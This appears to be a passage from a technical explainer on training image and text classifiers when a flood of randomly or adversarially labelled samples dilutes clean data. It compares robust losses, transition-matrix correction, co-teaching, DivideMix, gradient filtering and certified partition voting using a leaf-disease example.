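In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, training with MAE gave much higher accuracy than training with cross-entropy when many labels were wrong. With 60% of MNIST labels wrong, which is the same mixture of labels as in a flood with α = 2, accuracy was 98.0% with MAE and 58.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it was 53.3% with MAE and 30.8% with cross-entropy.

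The drawback of MAE is slow training. Cross-entropy multiplies each sample's gradient by 1/u, where u is the probability the model gives the label, so a label with a probability of 1% counts 100 times as much as it would under MAE. This helps the model learn difficult clean samples but does harm when labels are random. Without this factor, MAE's gradient almost vanishes when u is small. A network with 100 classes starts with u near 1%, so MAE's initial push towards the right label is about a hundredth as strong as cross-entropy's. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) compares the two losses on clean CIFAR-100 data. The best accuracy with MAE in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven.

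They proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

L_q = (1 − u^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and is equivalent to mean absolute error (MAE) at q = 1. With the usual setting of q = 0.7, a label to which the model assigns probability u = 1% gets a weight of about 4, compared with 100 under cross-entropy and 1 under MAE.

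The choice of loss also affects how much the flood flattens predicted probabilities. In a coin-toss flood with α = 9, a model that minimises cross-entropy gives a leaf that looks diseased a 55% probability of disease. With generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7 the probability is 66%, and with MAE it is 100%. The 100% doesn't mean that disease is certain, because MAE also gives 100% to a leaf whose true chance of disease is 60%.

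Generalised cross-entropy raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 82.5% with 60% label noise, and from 53.8% to 64.1% with 80% noise. Zhang and Sabuncu also tested a case like the flood of shoes and cars, replacing 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set with randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images. A truncated version of their loss, which ignores samples whose labels the model gives a low probability, scored 79.6%, compared with 62.9% for cross-entropy.

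More recent work makes other losses symmetric. Lemire Paquin and colleagues subtract from any loss its average over all K labels, so that the new loss always sums to zero. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives

−z_y + (1/K) Σ_k z_k,

where z_k is the logit for class k and y is the given label. They prove that, under mild conditions, this is essentially the only convex symmetric loss. It has no lower limit, so they rescale the logits to keep training stable. They also combine it with MAE in a loss called α-MAE, whose α is an adjustable setting unrelated to the flood ratio.

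### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If the grower knows how the flood changes the labels, she can build that knowledge into training. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, use a transition matrix T, in which T_ij is the probability that a sample of true class i carries label j. For a coin-toss flood with two classes and α = 9,

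T = [0.55 0.45; 0.45 0.55],

with one row for each true class.

In forward correction, the model predicts the true class, and the training program converts that prediction into the probability of each label before computing the loss. If each label has a 45% chance of being wrong and the model gives disease a probability p, the label "diseased" should appear with probability 0.55p + 0.45(1 − p), or 0.45 + 0.1p. Cross-entropy is lowest when this matches the observed label frequency, which happens when p is the true probability. The model therefore doesn't have to move its predictions toward 0.5 to fit the data.

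Backward correction changes the loss instead, using the inverse of T:

T⁻¹ = [5.5 −4.5; −4.5 5.5].

When a photograph is labelled "diseased", its corrected loss is 5.5 times the ordinary loss for "diseased" minus 4.5 times the loss for "healthy". A truly diseased leaf carries the right label 55% of the time, so its average corrected loss is

0.55(5.5L_D − 4.5L_H) + 0.45(5.5L_H − 4.5L_D) = L_D,

which is what it would be with clean labels. The average is right, but the large coefficients make individual losses vary widely. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction, which doesn't need the inverse, worked better.

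A transition matrix can correct for a single-label flood even when the flood has made the wrong label the most common one for diseased leaves. At α = 9 with every added label "healthy", truly diseased leaves carry the label "diseased" 10% of the time and healthy leaves never do. A model trained with the right matrix learns that a 10% rate of "diseased" labels means disease, which no symmetric loss can do. But the method works only if the matrix is accurate, the flood has the same mixture of leaves as the clean data, and the grower's own labels contain few mistakes.

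Correcting the loss also doesn't prevent memorisation. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that if each class's own label is the most common one in its row of T, a network that can memorise the training set minimises the corrected loss by fitting every given label, so training ends up in the same place as it would without the correction.

### Estimating the matrix

Patrini and colleagues estimate T without any verified labels. Their method assumes that every class has some perfect examples, such as an unmistakably diseased leaf. A well-fitted network's predicted label probabilities for such an example give the row of T for its class. In practice, they have to pick the example by the network's confidence, which is unreliable when the correct label is only a few percentage points more common than the next. In Zhang and Sabuncu's CIFAR-100 tests with 20% noise, forward correction scored 63.2% with the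 true T and 39.2% with an estimated T, compared with 58.7% for no correction.

A trusted set makes the estimate easier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, wrong labels included.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of one class and average its predicted probabilities. The averages form that class's row of the matrix.
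3. Repeat for the other classes.
4. Train a new network on all the data, with forward correction for untrusted samples and the ordinary loss for trusted ones.

Suppose the grower has 100 verified photographs of diseased leaves, and the first network's average disease probability for them is 54%, so the row is 0.54 and 0.46, close to the true values. If the individual predictions vary by about five percentage points, the average of 100 is accurate to about half a percentage point, apart from any systematic error in the network.

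Hendrycks and colleagues name data poisoning as one source of the errors they want to correct, but their experiments corrupt labels at random. They tested eleven corruption strengths from 0 to 1. For uniform noise, the strength is the noise share ρ. The table gives the average error across these strengths on IMDB film reviews, a two-class task, and on CIFAR-100, with 5% of the training data trusted in each case.

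| Data and corruption | Trusted data only | All data, no correction | All data, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, uniform | 36.9% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| IMDB, flipped | 36.9% | 49.2% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 82.4% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100, flipped | 82.4% | 62.1% | 27.1% |

Correction helped far more with flipped labels than with uniform noise. Flipping changes each class's label to one particular wrong label, and at high noise levels these wrong labels outnumber the right ones. Under uniform noise, the right label is still the most common, so there is less to correct. The grower should therefore expect only a modest gain from this method against a large volume of samples labelled at random, and a larger gain if the labels are skewed.

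### Selecting and relabelling samples during training

Some methods use the tendency of networks to learn the shared pattern before the noise. In *co-teaching*, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, introduced, two networks with different starting weights train side by side:

1. Both networks calculate the loss on every sample in the same batch.
2. Each selects the samples on which its own loss is lowest.
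3. Each updates its weights using only the samples that the other selected.
4. The share of samples kept starts at 100% and falls over the first ten epochs to 1 − τ, where τ is the estimated proportion of wrong labels.

Exchanging the selections helps because a network trained on its own selections keeps reinforcing its own mistakes. The networks also select afresh from each batch, so a photograph that both reject early on can return later, which a permanent filter wouldn't allow.

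On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong, equivalent to α = 1.25, co-teaching scored 74.0% and ordinary training 48.9%. With 20% of the labels wrong, co-teaching scored 82.3%, less than the 84.6% from forward correction with an estimated matrix. Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate, which they assumed they knew. They also tested other values of τ on MNIST with half of the labels wrong. Accuracy was 91.3% with τ at the true rate, 75.9% at half that rate and 79.4% at 1.5 times it. The best result, 98.6%, came from a τ 25% above the true rate, perhaps because most of the extra samples discarded were mislabelled ones that the networks had failed to rank last.

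For a uniformly random flood with α = 9, τ should be at least 45% for two classes and 81% for ten. Selection may be difficult even with two classes. If a network is right on 60% of leaves and keeps samples whose labels match its predictions, only 65% of the labels it keeps are correct, compared with 55% before selection. The method has to build on that small improvement before the network starts memorising the labels.

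*DivideMix* keeps the photographs it distrusts but replaces their labels. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, also train two networks. After a short period of ordinary training, the method repeats these steps:

1. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of all samples. The curve with the lower average represents samples that are probably clean.
2. Keep the labels of those samples, and treat the rest as photographs without labels. Each network uses the other's division.
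3. Adjust the kept labels by blending them with the model's predictions, giving a label more weight if it is more likely to be clean.
4. Give each unlabelled photograph a new label by averaging the predictions of both networks.
5. Train on both groups together.

DivideMix does not require a value for ρ, but it relies on a visible difference in loss between correct and wrong labels. As with ranking by loss, this difference is clear at α = 0.25 but so small at α = 9 that ordinary variation between photographs could easily hide it.

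If the division does work, an in-distribution flood becomes useful. The grower's attacker has given her 9,000 real leaf photographs, and relabelling them with 90% accuracy would reduce the share of wrong labels in her training set from 45% to 9%. The remaining errors would be concentrated on leaves that are hard for the model to classify, though, and relabelling would not help with out-of-distribution samples such as pictures of shoes.

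*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) shows that wrong labels do not always produce higher losses than correct ones. When the wrong label was plausible for a degraded input, networks fitted it as easily as a correct label. The losses for wrong and correct labels then merged, and methods that relied on the gap between them failed at high noise levels. An attacker could try to cause this by uploading blurred photos of leaves, although random labels on blurred photos may do less harm to diagnosis from sharp ones.

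### Trimming and gradient filtering

Robust statistics offers similar methods with a firmer theoretical basis. A trimmed estimator fits a model, drops the samples with the highest losses and refits, repeating until the set of kept samples stops changing. Like co-teaching, it requires an estimate of how many samples to drop.

SEVER, a method by Diakonikolas and colleagues, filters samples by their gradients instead of their losses. It trains a model, calculates the gradient of the loss on each sample, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then scores each sample by the size of its gradient's component in that direction, removes the highest-scoring samples, retrains and repeats. This suits crafted poison, because a few samples can shift a model only if their gradients are large or point the same way. The method's guarantee assumes that poison makes up a small fraction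 of the data.

A flood of samples with coin-toss labels breaks that assumption and is also hard to detect from the score. In logistic regression, a sample's gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. At α = 9, a model that fits the frequencies assigns the correct label a probability of 0.55, so the gap is 0.45 for a correct label and 0.55 for a wrong one. SEVER squares these gaps, so a wrong label scores only 1.5 times as high as a correct one on the same kind of leaf. At α = 0.25, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, so the wrong label scores 81 times as high.

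### Certified training by partition and vote

Some training methods come with a proof that a given number of added samples can't change a prediction. Deep Partition Aggregation, by Levine and Feizi, assigns each sample to one of k groups using a fixed rule based on the sample's content. The defender trains a separate model on each group and takes a majority vote. An added sample enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote, whatever it contains.

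Suppose the grower divides 1,000 clean photographs into 50 groups of about 20, and 40 of the 50 models call a new leaf "diseased". An attacker must switch 15 votes to force a tie, so no 14 added samples can change the prediction. A flood of 9,000 samples is more than 600 times that number and puts about 180 random labels into every group.

Using more groups would not solve the problem. With k groups, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold only against fewer than k/2 added samples, so a guarantee against 9,000 would need more than 18,000 groups. The grower has only 1,000 clean photographs, and each group needs at least one to produce a useful model, which keeps the certified α below 0.5. If each group needs 20, the certified α stays below 0.025.

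The vote can still be right after a flood larger than the guarantee covers. If each of the 50 models had an independent 60% chance of classifying a leaf correctly after a random flood, the majority would be right more than 90% of the time. But the proof no longer applies, and 9,000 carefully chosen samples could overturn every vote.

### Accuracy at the same noise level

The figures above from 2016 to 2020 are mostly of historical interest, because later methods have beaten them on the same datasets. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared older and newer loss functions in one set of experiments. The table gives each loss function's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uniformly chosen wrong labels, and the flood ratio that would produce the same mixture.

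| Loss | No wrong labels | 40% wrong (α = 0.8) | 60% wrong (α = 2) | 80% wrong (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 51.9% | 32.6% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 47.9% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 56.3% | 39.9% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 81.8% | 62.1% |

On the harder CIFAR-100, MAE scored only 16.7% even with clean labels, while α-MAE scored 74.0% and cross-entropy 77.3%. With 80% of the labels wrong, α-MAE scored 29.9% and cross-entropy 14.7%.

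Training settings affect accuracy nearly as much as the choice of loss. On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, a different learning-rate schedule raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 14.7% to 21.7%. The same change, combined with a different way of rescaling the logits, raised the accuracy of a symmetric version of generalised cross-entropy from 31.6% to 43.9%. Generalised cross-entropy itself also did far worse in the table than in Zhang and Sabuncu's tests, where it reached 64.1% at 80% noise.

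Part of that difference probably comes from early stopping. Zhang and Sabuncu reported accuracy at the epoch with the best validation score, which gave ordinary cross-entropy 74.1% at 60% noise. Co-teaching had the same score at 50% noise, averaged by Han and colleagues over the last ten epochs. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but much of a robust method's apparent advantage may come from comparing it with a baseline that was trained for too long.

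The robust losses perform more similarly on real label errors. CIFAR-10N contains labels from human annotators, and on its noisiest version the six losses that Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested scored between 77.2% and 81.3%, with α-MAE the highest. They didn't report cross-entropy there. On 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images, their symmetric version of generalised cross-entropy scored 74.0%, compared with 61.2% for cross-entropy and 68.3% for the best earlier loss. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes methods that discourage memorisation through the loss or similar constraints as flexible and easy to combine with others, but often inadequate under severe noise.

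### When the clean samples stay in place

All the tests of robust losses and co-teaching above replaced existing labels and added no samples. With 80% of its labels wrong, the CIFAR-10 training set in the last table contained the equivalent of about 5,600 clean images and 44,400 uninformative ones. A flood with α = 8 would keep all 50,000 clean images and add 400,000 uninformative ones.

The theory by Ghosh and colleagues suggests how much it matters whether noise replaces existing labels or is added to them. With a symmetric loss, the excess error on true labels is at most (1 + α) times a sampling error, which in the usual bounds shrinks with the square root of the training set's size. At α = 8, the bound grows ninefold if the noise replaces labels, because the training set stays the same size. If the noise is added, the training set is nine times larger and the sampling error is a third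 as big, so the bound only triples.

The dilution experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, which kept the clean images, also suggest that the gap between cross-entropy and robust losses is likely to be smaller in a real flood than in the benchmarks. In those experiments, ordinary cross-entropy with a tuned learning rate reached 85% on CIFAR-10 at α = 10, while the best loss in the table reached only 62.1% at a slightly lower noise level.

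Some of the gain from these methods should remain when uninformative samples are added to the clean data instead of replacing part of it. Added labels are as easy to memorise as replaced ones, so a loss that delays memorisation still helps when training runs too long or there is no trusted set for deciding when to stop. Correction for skewed labels should also still help, because extra clean data doesn't restore a reversed majority. The benefit of relabelling is less certain, since recovering training examples is most useful when clean ones are scarce. These are inferences, and a direct test would have to run each method with the number of clean samples fixed.

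### The cost compared with more clean data

Changing the loss requires almost nothing beyond tuning one or two settings. Co-teaching and DivideMix train two networks. Correction with a trusted set requires two training runs plus the verified labels. If the pathologist takes 30 seconds per photograph, 200 verified labels take her 100 minutes, and 1,000 take a little over eight hours.

Those 1,000 extra labels would help a lot under a heavy flood. If the grower has 1,000 clean photographs and 9,000 random ones, the same bound implies that adding 1,000 clean photographs cuts the possible excess error by almost half. Doubling a clean dataset would cut it by only 29%.

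Training on a small set of verified labels plus untrusted data can also work better than training on a larger verified set alone. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues with uniform noise, a network trained on 12,500 trusted images alone had an average error of 52.2%. With only 2,500 trusted images and the remaining 47,500 corrected, the average error was 42.4%. The untrusted set helped because it contained many clean samples at most of the noise levels tested.

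If the grower still knows which 1,000 photographs are her own, and all the others have labels chosen by coin toss, the extra labels add no useful information. Training on her own photographs alone reduces the bound to about a third of its value with the others included, and takes a tenth of the computation per epoch. Robust training is useful when clean and uninformative samples have arrived through the same channel and she can no longer separate them.
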